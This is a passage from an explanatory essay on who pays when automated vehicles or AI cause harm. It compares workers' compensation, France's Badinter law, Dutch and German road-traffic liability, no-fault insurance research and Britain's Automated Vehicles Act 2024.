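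Limited benefits were still much better than most families had been getting. Under New Jersey's 1911 law, the widow and two children of a man who had earned the average wage of $14.83 a week would receive 45 per cent of that wage, or $6.67 a week, for up to 300 weeks. Fishback and Kantor value those payments at $1,840 at the time of death, about two and a half years' income. Under the old system, a family with a 50 per cent chance of receiving one year's income could expect half a year's income on average. In 1915, only 2.9 per cent of bereaved families in an Ohio survey and 9.4 per cent in a Connecticut survey received nothing.

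Employers also supported the change because they feared large jury awards, and some expected legislatures to abolish their defences anyway. They recovered part of the cost by paying lower wages, although unions were better able to prevent this. Fishback and Kantor argue that workers gained even where their wages fell, because few could buy adequate accident insurance on their own. They estimate that a family that moved from Virginia, which still used negligence, to Maryland, which had workers' compensation, could have reduced its savings by 18 to 25 per cent of the sample average.

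The party legally required to pay may therefore not bear the whole cost. A robotaxi company could raise its fares to cover injuries to pedestrians, as employers reduced wages. But this would pass the cost to passengers, who benefit from the service, and a pedestrian who never rides in a robotaxi would pay nothing.

### Fewer deaths from machines, more in coal mines

Reformers expected employers to prevent more accidents once they had to pay for them. Workers' compensation may have had this effect in factories. Fishback and Kantor describe a 1976 study in which Chelius examined deaths from machinery in 26 states between 1900 and 1940 and found that compensation laws reduced the death rate. When Buffum reanalysed the data in 1992, some versions of the analysis showed a smaller reduction that could have been due to chance.

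In coal mining, the laws seem to have had the opposite effect. Fishback compared the 23 leading coal states from 1903 to 1930 and found that workers' compensation was associated with a 28 per cent higher rate of fatal accidents. Buffum found a 19 per cent increase in a slightly different sample. Better reporting may explain some of this, though deaths are harder to hide than injuries.

In Fishback and Kantor's explanation, mine owners paid miners by the ton, so a miner earned more if he finished loading his car before he stopped to put up new roof props. If the roof then fell on him, he would probably have received little or nothing under the old rules, because he had been careless. Workers' compensation made this risk less costly for him and his family. An owner could have stopped miners from taking it only by having supervisors constantly check remote parts of the mine, which would have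 cost more than paying the claims.

The miner could therefore prevent roof falls at the lowest cost, while a factory owner could supervise machines much more easily. Driving software is like the factory machine in this respect, because its developer can correct a fault in every car with one update. A pedestrian also has much less to gain from taking a risk than a miner who was paid by the ton. Still, the coal result suggests that guaranteed compensation can affect how much care people take.

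### France's Badinter law

France applied a similar principle to traffic in the *Loi du 5 juillet 1985*, known as the Badinter law. It covers accidents involving a motor vehicle, but not trains or trams running on their own tracks. The driver or keeper owes the compensation, and the vehicle's insurer normally pays it. Neither can avoid paying by blaming another person or an unforeseeable event.

Pedestrians, cyclists and passengers receive full compensation for bodily injury even if they were careless. They lose it only if their own fault was "inexcusable" and was the sole cause of the accident. This exception does not apply to victims who are under 16 or over 70, or who have an officially recognised disability of at least 80 per cent. No victim who deliberately sought the injury can claim from the person who caused the accident.

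French judges have made the exception very narrow. The Cour de cassation (1987) defined inexcusable fault as a deliberate fault of exceptional gravity that exposes someone, without good reason, to a danger they should have known about. A pedestrian who ran across a road without taking any precautions did not meet this definition, and neither did one who ran out from behind a van in heavy traffic. Vincent Meincke, who lost his claim in California because he crossed in the middle of the block, would almost certainly have won under this rule. But the Cour de cassation (2019) upheld a decision denying compensation to a dead pedestrian's family because of the pedestrian's inexcusable fault.

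The law protects drivers much less. A driver's own fault can reduce or eliminate their compensation, so someone injured while supervising a driver-assistance system could still lose some or all of it for having looked away. A pedestrian's carelessness can also reduce compensation for damaged property, such as a phone, but the law treats damage to prescribed medical equipment like bodily injury.

The insurer must make an offer within eight months of an accident that causes bodily injury, but the offer can be provisional if the victim's condition has not stabilised. If it misses the deadline, it owes interest at twice the legal rate. Brochu (2026), in *Compte rendu du colloque annuel du Master II Droit des assurances*, reports that these penalties sometimes greatly exceed the compensation and that most of the law's articles have never changed.

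If a car has no driver, the victim has to identify its keeper, whom French courts define as the person with the power to use, direct and control it. Brochu describes a woman who was injured when her car moved after she got out to open her garage. The court held that she was still its keeper. In another case, a tourist who rented a quad bike became its keeper, although the rental firm had chosen the route and accompanied the trip.

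A robotaxi passenger chooses a destination but does not control the car, so the company operating it is the more natural keeper. It is less clear who keeps a privately owned driverless car, because the owner decides when it travels but the maker's software steers it. French law does not require an employee who drives the employer's vehicle within the assigned task to compensate the victim, because the employer remains the keeper.

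### The Dutch and German rules

Dutch law protects adults less than French law does, but it also compensates young children in full in almost every case. Article 185 of the Road Traffic Act applies to road accidents involving a motor vehicle and someone not in one, such as a pedestrian or cyclist. It does not cover the vehicle's passengers, other moving vehicles or loose animals. The vehicle's owner is liable by default, and the insurer pays. *Spoorboekje artikel 185 WVW* (2013), a guide from the Dutch insurers' association, Verbond van Verzekeraars, explains how to calculate the payment.

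A court first decides whether the accident was due to force majeure, meaning that the motorist was not at fault in any way. A pedestrian's mistake counts towards this defence only if it was so unlikely that a reasonable driver did not have to allow for it. The motorist has to prove force majeure, and owes an adult victim nothing if they succeed. SWOV, the Dutch institute for road safety research, notes that courts accept the defence only in exceptional cases.

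Otherwise, the insurer divides the damage according to how much each side's mistakes contributed to the danger. It then adjusts the result for fairness, considering the vehicle's mass and speed, how blameworthy each mistake was and how serious the injuries are. A victim aged 14 or over receives at least 50 per cent, and a younger child receives 100 per cent. Neither guarantee applies if the victim caused the accident intentionally or through recklessness bordering on intent. This is also the only exception to the motorist's duty to pay a child under 14, so even a careful driver who could not have stopped owes the child full compensation.

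Health insurers and other organisations that have already paid some of the victim's costs cannot use the 50 and 100 per cent guarantees when they claim the money back from the motorist. This shows that the guarantees exist mainly to protect injured people. It also means that motorists as a group do not pay for all the harm in these accidents.

In Germany, section 7 of the Road Traffic Act makes a vehicle's keeper strictly liable for injuries caused by its operation. The keeper is usually the person or company that runs the vehicle at its own expense, and the keeper's compulsory insurance covers the claim. The keeper can plead force majeure only for extraordinary events from outside traffic, so a pedestrian stepping into the road does not qualify. If a thief takes the car, the thief is liable instead, unless the keeper's carelessness made the theft possible. The Act exempts most vehicles that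 cannot exceed 20 kilometres per hour.

Unlike French law, German law lets a pedestrian's fault reduce the payment, sometimes to nothing. But a child under ten is not responsible for an accident with a motor vehicle unless they acted intentionally. The keeper's strict liability for death and injury is normally limited to €5 million per accident, but since 2017 the limit has been €10 million if an automated driving function caused the harm.

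### One crash under four rules

Suppose a car hits a pedestrian who was looking at her phone. Her injuries cost $100,000, and a court finds her 40 per cent at fault and the driver 60 per cent.

| Rule | What she receives | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Contributory negligence | $0 | Any carelessness defeats the claim |
| Comparative fault | $60,000 | She loses her 40 per cent share |
| French rule | $100,000 | Her fault was not the sole cause |
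| Dutch rule, aged 14 or over | Usually $60,000 or more | The fairness adjustment can increase the driver's 60 per cent |
| Dutch rule, under 14 | $100,000 | The child's carelessness does not count |

An adult would probably also receive close to $60,000 under German law, although a court could increase the keeper's share because of the danger a moving car creates.

The rules differ more as the pedestrian's share of the fault grows. Pure comparative fault reduces her compensation in proportion to that share. The Dutch rule does the same for an adult but, before any fairness adjustment, pays at least half the loss. If she were 80 per cent at fault and her loss were $100,000, she would receive $20,000 under pure comparative fault, at least $50,000 in the Netherlands and the full $100,000 in France. In most American states she would receive nothing, because she would be more than half at fault.

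If nobody can show that the driver did anything wrong, the pedestrian has no negligence claim under either American rule, however careful she was. In France and Germany she does not need to prove fault, and in the Netherlands the motorist has to disprove it. The difference matters for driving software because an injured pedestrian may never find out why the car failed to stop.

### Would people take less care?

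SWOV reports that there is no evidence the Dutch rule makes cyclists or pedestrians behave more dangerously, which is an obvious concern if someone else always pays. It considers this unlikely because they are so vulnerable in a crash. This is a good argument, but SWOV does not cite a study that compared their behaviour with and without the rule.

Most of the statistical research is on American no-fault car insurance. People injured in a crash claim from their own insurer, and many states restrict their right to sue the driver who caused it. This reduces what a dangerous driver has to pay, whereas the Badinter law makes the driver's side pay more. The research is still useful for judging what might happen if a compensation scheme protected AI makers from lawsuits.

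*The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2003) estimates that no-fault limits on liability increased traffic deaths by about 6 per cent, which would be 2,400 to 3,200 deaths a year across the whole country. It uses data from every state between 1970 and 1998. Because many states had introduced no-fault rules and compulsory insurance together, it compares no-fault states with states that had only compulsory insurance. The estimate was smaller and no longer statistically significant when the analysis was limited to the four-year window around each law's adoption, though this left far fewer observations.

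Other researchers disagree about whether deaths increased at all. As Cohen and Dehejia recount, a 1982 study by Landes found that no-fault laws raised deaths, but Zador and Lund repeated the analysis with more years of data and found the opposite. *The Effect of No-Fault Automobile Insurance on Driver Behavior and Automobile Accidents* (Loughran, 2001) examined 16 states that adopted no-fault between 1971 and 1976, and found no evidence of more fatal accidents and no link between no-fault and driver negligence. *The Incentive Effects of No Fault Automobile Insurance*, which covers 1982 to 1994, did find higher rates of fatal accidents in no-fault states. No-fault laws may well have caused some deaths, but the 6 per cent figure is uncertain.

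Cohen and Dehejia also estimated that wider insurance coverage increased traffic deaths, by about 2 per cent for each percentage-point fall in the share of uninsured drivers. If this is right, the French and Dutch systems may have the same problem, because they rely on insurance too. But even fully insured drivers have a reason to avoid crashes, since they could be killed. A software company faces no such danger, so having to pay for injuries probably does more to make it careful.

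### Payments and premiums

These schemes can compensate victims in full or only in part. Workers' compensation was a compromise in which employers accepted liability for more accidents in exchange for paying less for each one. The Badinter law, by contrast, lets pedestrians recover all their losses from bodily injury.

Premiums are a more serious concern. Insurance Journal (2010) reports that RAND, a research organisation, found injury costs were 12 per cent higher under American no-fault insurance than under ordinary liability in 1987, and 73 per cent higher by 2004. RAND attributed most of the increase to medical costs. People with no-fault insurance used more specialised treatment, and car insurers may have paid bills that health insurers would have covered in other states.

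Michigan was an extreme example, because it required every driver to have unlimited medical coverage. *Reducing Michigan Auto Insurance Rates* (Heaton, 2010) found that the average injury claim there cost 57 per cent more than elsewhere. The average premium in 2007 was $928 in Michigan and $795 in the rest of the country. According to *How Does Tort Law Affect Consumer Auto Insurance Costs?*, households spent 12 per cent less on car insurance after their states repealed no-fault. But *The Impact of No-Fault Legislation on Automobile Insurance*, which covers 1994 to 2007, associates no-fault laws with lower total insurance losses. Costs therefore seem to depend heavily on which treatments the insurance covers and how well the state controls medical prices.

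A higher premium may also just cover losses that victims used to bear. In the example above, changing from comparative fault to the French rule would cost the driver's insurer another $40,000 and save the pedestrian the same amount. Society would be no poorer unless people became less careful or claims cost more to process.

### Making the manufacturer pay the insurer back

Quick compensation can leave a defect hidden. If an insurer makes a fair offer within eight months, the victim has little reason to spend years trying to obtain the car's software logs. The lawsuit over the Key Largo crash made Tesla's design choices public because it went to trial instead of settling. Workers' compensation avoids part of this problem, because an injured worker can usually still bring a design-defect claim against an outside company that made the machine.

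An insurer that has paid a claim can generally take over the legal rights of the person it paid or insured and use them to recover money from the manufacturer. Britain's law on automated vehicles provides for this. Insurers also see many crashes, so they may notice a pattern that no single victim could.

Suppose proving that a car's software is defective would cost $150,000, and the insurer has a 30 per cent chance of winning. Suing over one $20,000 injury would bring in only $6,000 on average, so the insurer would not do it. If the same fault caused 50 such injuries, the insurer could combine them into one $1 million case, and the average return of $300,000 would make suing worthwhile.

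But this may still not make the manufacturer fix the fault. In the earlier delivery-robot example, the redesign paid for itself only if the manufacturer bore at least half the cost of the injuries it prevented. If insurers recovered only 30 per cent of their payouts from the manufacturer, it would be better off leaving the robots as they were.

Contracts can further reduce what an insurer recovers from the developer, because an insurer using a delivery firm's rights is bound by any limit the firm accepted on the developer's liability to it. That limit does not bind an insurer that takes over the victim's rights instead. The EU's new Product Liability Directive allows such claims, and the insurer could then use the directive's rules on disclosing evidence.

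Insurers can also put pressure on manufacturers without suing, by charging more to insure models that cause more injuries. Under workers' compensation, insurers similarly offered lower premiums to safer mines. Setting premiums this way requires good crash statistics rather than proof of a defect, but it influences manufacturers only if buyers care about the premium and can choose a safer model. Making the operator pay is simpler when the same company develops and operates the cars, as Waymo does, because it can also fix the software.

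### Proposals for AI

In England, someone harmed by AI without anyone's negligence often has no claim. CMS's *UKJT consultation* summarises a draft legal statement by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group on how English law applies to new technology. According to the summary, losses "usually lie where they fall" unless someone was negligent or had promised a particular result. The main exception is AI built into a physical product. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports that the Taskforce saw no need for a separate AI liability system in its final statement, published in July.

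Some researchers favour no-fault schemes instead. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) compares three ways of dealing with harm from AI agents: ordinary lawsuits, legal immunity for companies that accept safeguards such as outside audits, and no-fault compensation, which would pay victims quickly without a dispute over who was to blame.

*Bridging Liability Gaps in the Age of AI* (Tran, 2025) proposes a narrower scheme for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new technology under supervision and with temporary exemptions from some rules. A state-backed fund, modelled on those for people injured by vaccines, would compensate anyone harmed by an approved test. There is a good argument for using public money, because the state has allowed the test and the public may benefit from it. But if taxpayers fund all the compensation, the company saves no money by running a safer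 test.

For automated vehicles, the American law professors Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin proposed in 2019 that manufacturers finance the fund. It would pay for injuries from the use of highly automated vehicles, without proof of fault or a defect, and would replace most lawsuits over those injuries. The scheme would begin once such vehicles made up about a quarter of all registered vehicles. Charging each manufacturer for the injuries its own cars caused would give it a strong reason to prevent them, whereas it would gain little by making its cars safer if every manufacturer paid the same amount per car.

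A fund for every kind of AI would be harder to design. Workers' compensation covers injuries at work and the Badinter law covers accidents involving a vehicle, and both are usually easy to identify. The forklift driver whose application a recruiter rejected because of a false AI summary has no injury that a doctor could examine, and he might not have got the job anyway. With a no-fault fund, he would not have to prove that anyone had been careless, but he would still have to show that he would have got the job without the mistake.

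## Laws that name a company in place of the driver

Compensation schemes such as France's Badinter law settle who pays after a crash, but if a car runs a red light while its software steers, the police still need to know who committed the offence. Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the government will decide in advance whether a vehicle can drive itself, and will hold a named company answerable for how it drives. While the software drives, the person behind the wheel will generally be immune from prosecution for how the car drives. These central provisions had not taken effect by mid-2026.

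### Why the Law Commissions wanted a clear line

The Act follows recommendations by the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission, two public bodies that review the law. Their *Automated Vehicles* (2022) gives the "problem of passivity" as a main reason, meaning the weakness in human monitoring that Bainbridge had described in 1983. The Commissions thought the law should not hold people accountable for failing to notice a problem once their attention had left the road. According to MLex's *Carmakers, software firms must be liable for self-driving vehicles*, they called the driver's immunity "an essential plank of the scheme". Prosecuting people for inattention would make little sense if they had been told they need not pay attention.

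Other countries define the human's duties less clearly. Under German law, the person behind the wheel must respond to "obvious circumstances", and under French law they must respond to emergency vehicles, even if the car has not issued a transition demand (an alert to take over). The Commissions thought this demanded too much. Someone listening to loud music may not hear a siren, and even attentive drivers often lose control when a tyre bursts. Under the Commissions' test, a self-driving vehicle must be safe enough even if the human responds only to a clear transition demand.

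The Commissions also declined to restrict anyone's use of the road to make way for automated vehicles. Groups representing pedestrians, cyclists and horse riders had told them that no group should face more danger than it does now. The Commissions' decision is the opposite of Miller McClintock's approach in Los Angeles, where pedestrians had to change their behaviour to suit the car.

### The company that answers for the driving

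To be authorised, a vehicle must be able to travel safely and legally with nobody controlling or monitoring it, at least on some roads and in some conditions. The government's safety principles must aim for a standard at least as high as that of careful and competent human drivers. Each vehicle must also have an "authorised self-driving entity", normally its manufacturer or software developer. This company must have a good reputation and sound finances, and it has general responsibility for keeping the vehicle up to the standard.

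If the car speeds or runs a red light, the government can fine the company, suspend the vehicle's authorisation, or order the company to prevent similar violations. It can also order the company to compensate road users for loss, inconvenience or annoyance. It could use that power in cases like the stalled robotaxis that delayed San Francisco's fire crews, as long as the car had broken a traffic rule or the company had broken a requirement.

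The Commissions did not want the penalties to be automatic. A human driver who stops in a box junction gets a £130 fine, but if an automated car stopped there, the regulator would first ask the company why. A single software fault can affect thousands of cars, so finding the cause matters more than collecting £130. The weakness is that this relies on the regulator to punish a company that explains its mistakes and then repeats them.

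When a vehicle has no responsible person on board, a licensed operator, which is also an organisation, must detect and deal with problems during the journey. In their full joint report, the Scottish Law Commission and its English counterpart explain that this duty should not fall on an individual watching remotely, because only an organisation can provide reliable connections, training, suitable equipment and a manageable workload. The delivery firm's supervisor, who has twelve video feeds to watch, does not control any of these conditions.

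### The user-in-charge

Other vehicles will need a "user-in-charge", a person who sits where they could take control but is not controlling the vehicle while its automated driving feature is on. This person commits no offence arising from the way the vehicle drives, with four exceptions:

- The car has issued a transition demand and the time for taking over has run out.
- The user gets out and leaves the car stopped or parked illegally.
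- The car uses a road without someone paying the required toll or charge.
- The user has tampered with the car so that the feature works where it is not authorised, or knows that someone else has.

The user keeps a driver's other duties, such as arranging insurance and making sure that children wear seat belts. The Commissions also recommended that users be sober, licensed and awake. The Act also makes it an offence to use a vehicle if its dangerous condition would have been obvious to a careful user when the feature came on. These duties are reasonable because the user can perform them without watching the road.

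The immunity covers offences and penalty charges, but not claims for compensation, which an older law deals with. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Robotaxis, ADAS and the regulatory framework for self-driving vehicles in Great Britain* describes the immunity as also protecting the user from liability for loss or damage, but the Act's wording does not go that far.

### The insurer pays first

Under the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, the insurer must compensate anyone injured in an accident that an automated vehicle causes while driving itself. The victim does not have to prove that anyone was careless. The insurer can then recover the money from anyone else who would have been liable to the victim, such as the manufacturer.

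The person behind the wheel can also claim from the insurer, whereas in an ordinary crash, as Goudkamp points out in *Automated Vehicle Liability and AI*, the driver is the one person the car's compulsory insurance does not protect. However, the insurer owes the person behind the wheel nothing if the accident was wholly due to their negligence in letting the car start driving itself when it was inappropriate.

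The Act also protects an outsider's right to compensation when the owner is careless. If the owner fails to install an update they should know is critical to safety, the policy can let the insurer refuse the owner's own claim. The insurer must still pay an injured pedestrian, but may then recover that money from the owner.

A pedestrian who was looking at her phone can still lose part of her compensation. Goudkamp criticises the method for calculating the reduction because it requires the court to imagine a claim against another person but doesn't specify who that person is. He suggests that Parliament could simply have excluded the defence of contributory negligence, which would have brought British law closer to French law.

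Parliament made the insurer liable first because suing a manufacturer is slow and expensive, and the manufacturer may be overseas. But Goudkamp notes that unless the insurer recovers its money, people who pay British insurance premiums bear the cost of a foreign company's mistake.

### One crash, second by second

Suppose the British scheme is fully in force and Leah's car has an authorised motorway feature with a ten-second transition period. The car reaches a flooded stretch it cannot handle. Leah ignores its demand to take over, and a van hits the car from behind.

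| Time | What happens | Who answers for the driving under criminal and regulatory law |
|---|---|---|
| 8:00:00 | Leah switches the feature on | The company |
| 8:10:00 | The car breaks the speed limit | The company, which may face an order or a fine |
| 8:20:00 | The car issues a transition demand | The company, whose car must keep driving safely and legally |
| 8:20:10 | The period ends and the car alerts her again | Leah, unless the car then fails to meet its safety requirements |
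| 8:20:25 | The car stops in a motorway lane | Leah, with the same exception |
| 8:20:40 | The van hits the car | Leah may face prosecution over the stop |

If the car had caused a crash at 8:20:05, Leah would have committed no driving offence, even if she had not yet looked up. If she had taken control at 8:20:08, she would have become the driver again. The Act would still protect her from prosecution for something the car had already set in motion, such as turning the wrong way into a one-way street, as long as she then drove as well as a careful and competent driver could in that situation.

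Ignoring a transition demand is not an offence in itself. According to the Commissions, a user whose car parks itself safely beside the road has done nothing illegal, but one whose car stops in a motorway lane could be guilty of careless or even dangerous driving. The company decided which the car would do. The Act protects Leah if the car breaches the requirement to deal safely with a user who does not respond, but the Commissions expected a controlled stop in the lane to meet the minimum standard, at least at first. The company could therefore satisfy its regulator with a design that exposes Leah to prosecution.

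Leah only partly fits the idea of a moral crumple zone, because she had a clear warning and some time to act on it. Ten seconds may not be enough, however. At 70 miles per hour, the car would travel about 1,000 feet in that time. The Commissions found no clear evidence on how long people need, although reviews suggested that ten seconds might be adequate. Some drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's simulator took more than 20 seconds when there was no emergency. The Act sets no number of seconds, but the government must require a period long enough for the user to prepare and take control.

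A user who is having a heart attack cannot take over, however much time they are given. The Commissions recommended a specific defence for this situation in Scotland, but the Act's chapter on users-in-charge does not contain one, so the user would have to rely on the general criminal law.

Compensation depends on whether the car was still driving itself when the van hit it. If it was, the insurer must pay the injured van driver without proof of fault. If Leah was legally driving, the van driver has to show that she was careless, which would probably be easy here. The same insurer covers both possibilities, so Goudkamp expects fewer disputes than if two insurers were blaming each other. But if Leah was injured too, the insurer would have a reason to argue that she was driving, because it would then owe her nothing under the 2018 Act.

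The Commissions recommended that a feature stop counting as "engaged" when the transition period ends. The 2024 Act leaves this to the terms of each vehicle's authorisation, while the test under the 2018 Act is whether anyone was controlling the car or needed to monitor it. Until a court rules on how these definitions interact, the handover could lead to the kind of dispute over who was driving that the scheme was meant to prevent.

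### What has taken effect

| Rule | Start date |
|---|---|
| Insurer pays first (2018 Act) | 21 April 2021 |
| Tampering offence extended to driving software | 1 January 2026 |
| Permits for automated passenger services | 15 May 2026 |
| Restrictions on marketing terms | 7 January 2027 |
| Authorisation, responsible companies and user-in-charge immunity | No date set as of 12 June 2026 |

The government cannot authorise any vehicle until Parliament has approved the safety principles. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) reports that consultation on a draft was due to run until 9 September 2026.

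The marketing rules are meant to stop companies from making driver assistance sound like automated driving. Companies will not be able to use terms such as "self-driving", "driverless" or "autonomous" to market a vehicle to British users unless the government has recognised that it can drive itself. They may still use these words for a single function, as in "autonomous emergency braking", if they do not suggest that the whole car drives itself. Tesla would apparently have to rename "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" for British customers unless it obtained such recognition. "Autopilot" is not on the list of restricted terms, but the Act also makes it an offence more broadly to mislead people into thinking that an unauthorised vehicle can drive itself safely.

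These rules put a duty on the company that writes the advertisement, which is much better able to prevent confusion than the driver is. The rules cannot prevent all confusion, because a driver may also come to trust a car that has performed well for months.

London's first robotaxi service did not use the new permits. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, reports that Uber's cars, which run software from the British company Wayve, operate as ordinary private hire vehicles and so legally need a human driver. That driver is not a user-in-charge and has no immunity under the 2024 Act. If the driver stopped watching the road and the car killed someone, they could face prosecution, as Rafaela Vasquez did after the Tempe crash.

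### American laws on who is driving

American states differ on who or what counts as the operator of a self-driving vehicle. Florida treats the automated driving system as the operator while it is engaged. A 2017 Texas law made the system's owner the operator, but only for judging compliance with traffic laws. Arizona has a similar rule for delivery robots.

Florida's rule protects a passenger from a traffic ticket but assigns the ticket to software, which cannot pay it. The Texas rule assigns it to the owner, who can. This works well for a robotaxi company that owns its fleet, but it is less clear for a private car, because the buyer may own the vehicle while the manufacturer controls the software. If "owner" means the buyer, the law could make the buyer answerable for driving that only the manufacturer can correct.

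Goudkamp notes that some states go further and make manufacturers liable for damage. For certain fleets that carry passengers on demand, Michigan requires the manufacturer to assume liability for crashes in which its automated system is at fault. Unlike a victim in Britain, a victim there may still have to show that the system was at fault.

Traffic law that assumes a human driver can be hard to enforce against a driverless car. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo after an illegal U-turn but could not write a ticket because nobody was driving. Under a state law passed in 2024, police have been able since July 2026 to issue manufacturers a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". The notice is not a fine, but it gives the Department of Motor Vehicles, which grants the companies' permits, a record of violations it can act on. As in Britain, the aim is to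 correct the software. The notice does not determine who compensates an injured person.

In Congress, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would require developers to prepare a safety case, a documented argument, with evidence, that their driving system is safe. It would also limit states' power to set performance standards. The bill mainly addresses whether a vehicle is safe enough to use, so it would not replace state rules on who is liable after a crash.

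### Cars that a human must still watch

The British scheme does not cover driver assistance. Goudkamp gives the example of a pedestrian hit by a car that its driver was properly monitoring. A software defect caused the crash, and the driver had no real chance to prevent it. The pedestrian cannot use the 2018 Act, because the car needed monitoring, and cannot successfully sue the driver, who was not careless. The pedestrian may be left with only a claim against the manufacturer, the kind of slow and expensive lawsuit that Parliament wanted to spare victims of self-driving cars.

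The driver remains fully responsible for the driving until the government recognises the car as self-driving, and so is worse off than a user-in-charge. A manufacturer could avoid becoming the responsible company by continuing to sell a very capable system as driver assistance. The marketing ban would limit what the manufacturer could call the system, but not how much of the driving the system did.

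In *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles*, the American legal scholar William Widen and the engineer Philip Koopman propose that courts judge a "computer driver" by the standard they apply to a human one, with the manufacturer paying for its negligence. A victim could then prove negligence by showing, for example, that the car ran a red light, and would not have to find the faulty code or design a better system. The human could not be blamed for failing to prevent a crash in the first ten seconds after the computer asked them to take over, or for longer if the situation required it.

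A fixed grace period would stop a manufacturer from escaping liability when its system hands over control just before impact, as Autopilot did in the Key Largo crash. But the rule is harder to defend when the human had agreed to watch the road. George McGee, the driver in that crash, could have seen the junction in time to stop, and a driver who ignores a visible hazard should not avoid all responsibility just because the car never sounded an alarm. The rule therefore suits automated driving better than driver assistance, where a court also needs to consider what the driver could see.

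### Promises, money and data

Some manufacturers have offered to accept liability without being legally required to. Volvo's chief executive, Håkan Samuelsson, said in 2015 that the company would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was in autonomous mode. In 2021 Mercedes became the first manufacturer to get approval for a lane-keeping system under a new United Nations regulation, and it later said it would take responsibility for crashes the system caused. In 2025 the Chinese carmaker BYD promised to cover losses from its automated parking feature in China.

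These promises cover the situations the company controls most, such as slow motorway traffic or a parking space. They are evidence that a manufacturer can bear such losses when it trusts its own system. But a public statement may not be an enforceable contract, and a company can change its policy for future customers. A promise also cannot give a driver immunity from prosecution. In Germany, where a vehicle's keeper is strictly liable anyway, such a promise mainly affects whether the keeper's insurer gets its money back.

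A legal duty is more dependable, but only while the company exists. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024. A private car can easily outlast the start-up that wrote its software. The British Act requires every authorised vehicle to have a responsible company at all times. If that company failed and no other took its place, the government could withdraw the authorisation, and owners would lose the self-driving feature they had paid for. Accident victims could still claim from the insurer, but the insurer might have nobody left to recover the money from.

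The scheme also depends on records that the company will usually hold. To claim immunity, Leah must prove that she was the user-in-charge and that the transition period had not ended. Her memory is weak evidence of what happened within a ten-second window, so she will need the car's log. If she argues instead that the car failed to deal safely with her lack of response, she only has to produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. Without the car's data, she may not be able to produce even that much evidence.

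The Commissions recommended that companies keep the basic data for 39 months, which covers the usual three-year deadline for injury claims plus three months to request the records. The 2018 Act has no rules on this. The 2024 Act makes it a crime for the company to give the government false safety information, and allows regulations that require data sharing with insurers and public authorities. The Act does not itself guarantee that Leah can see the log. The regulations should give her that right, because the company that holds the log may avoid a penalty if the blame falls on her.
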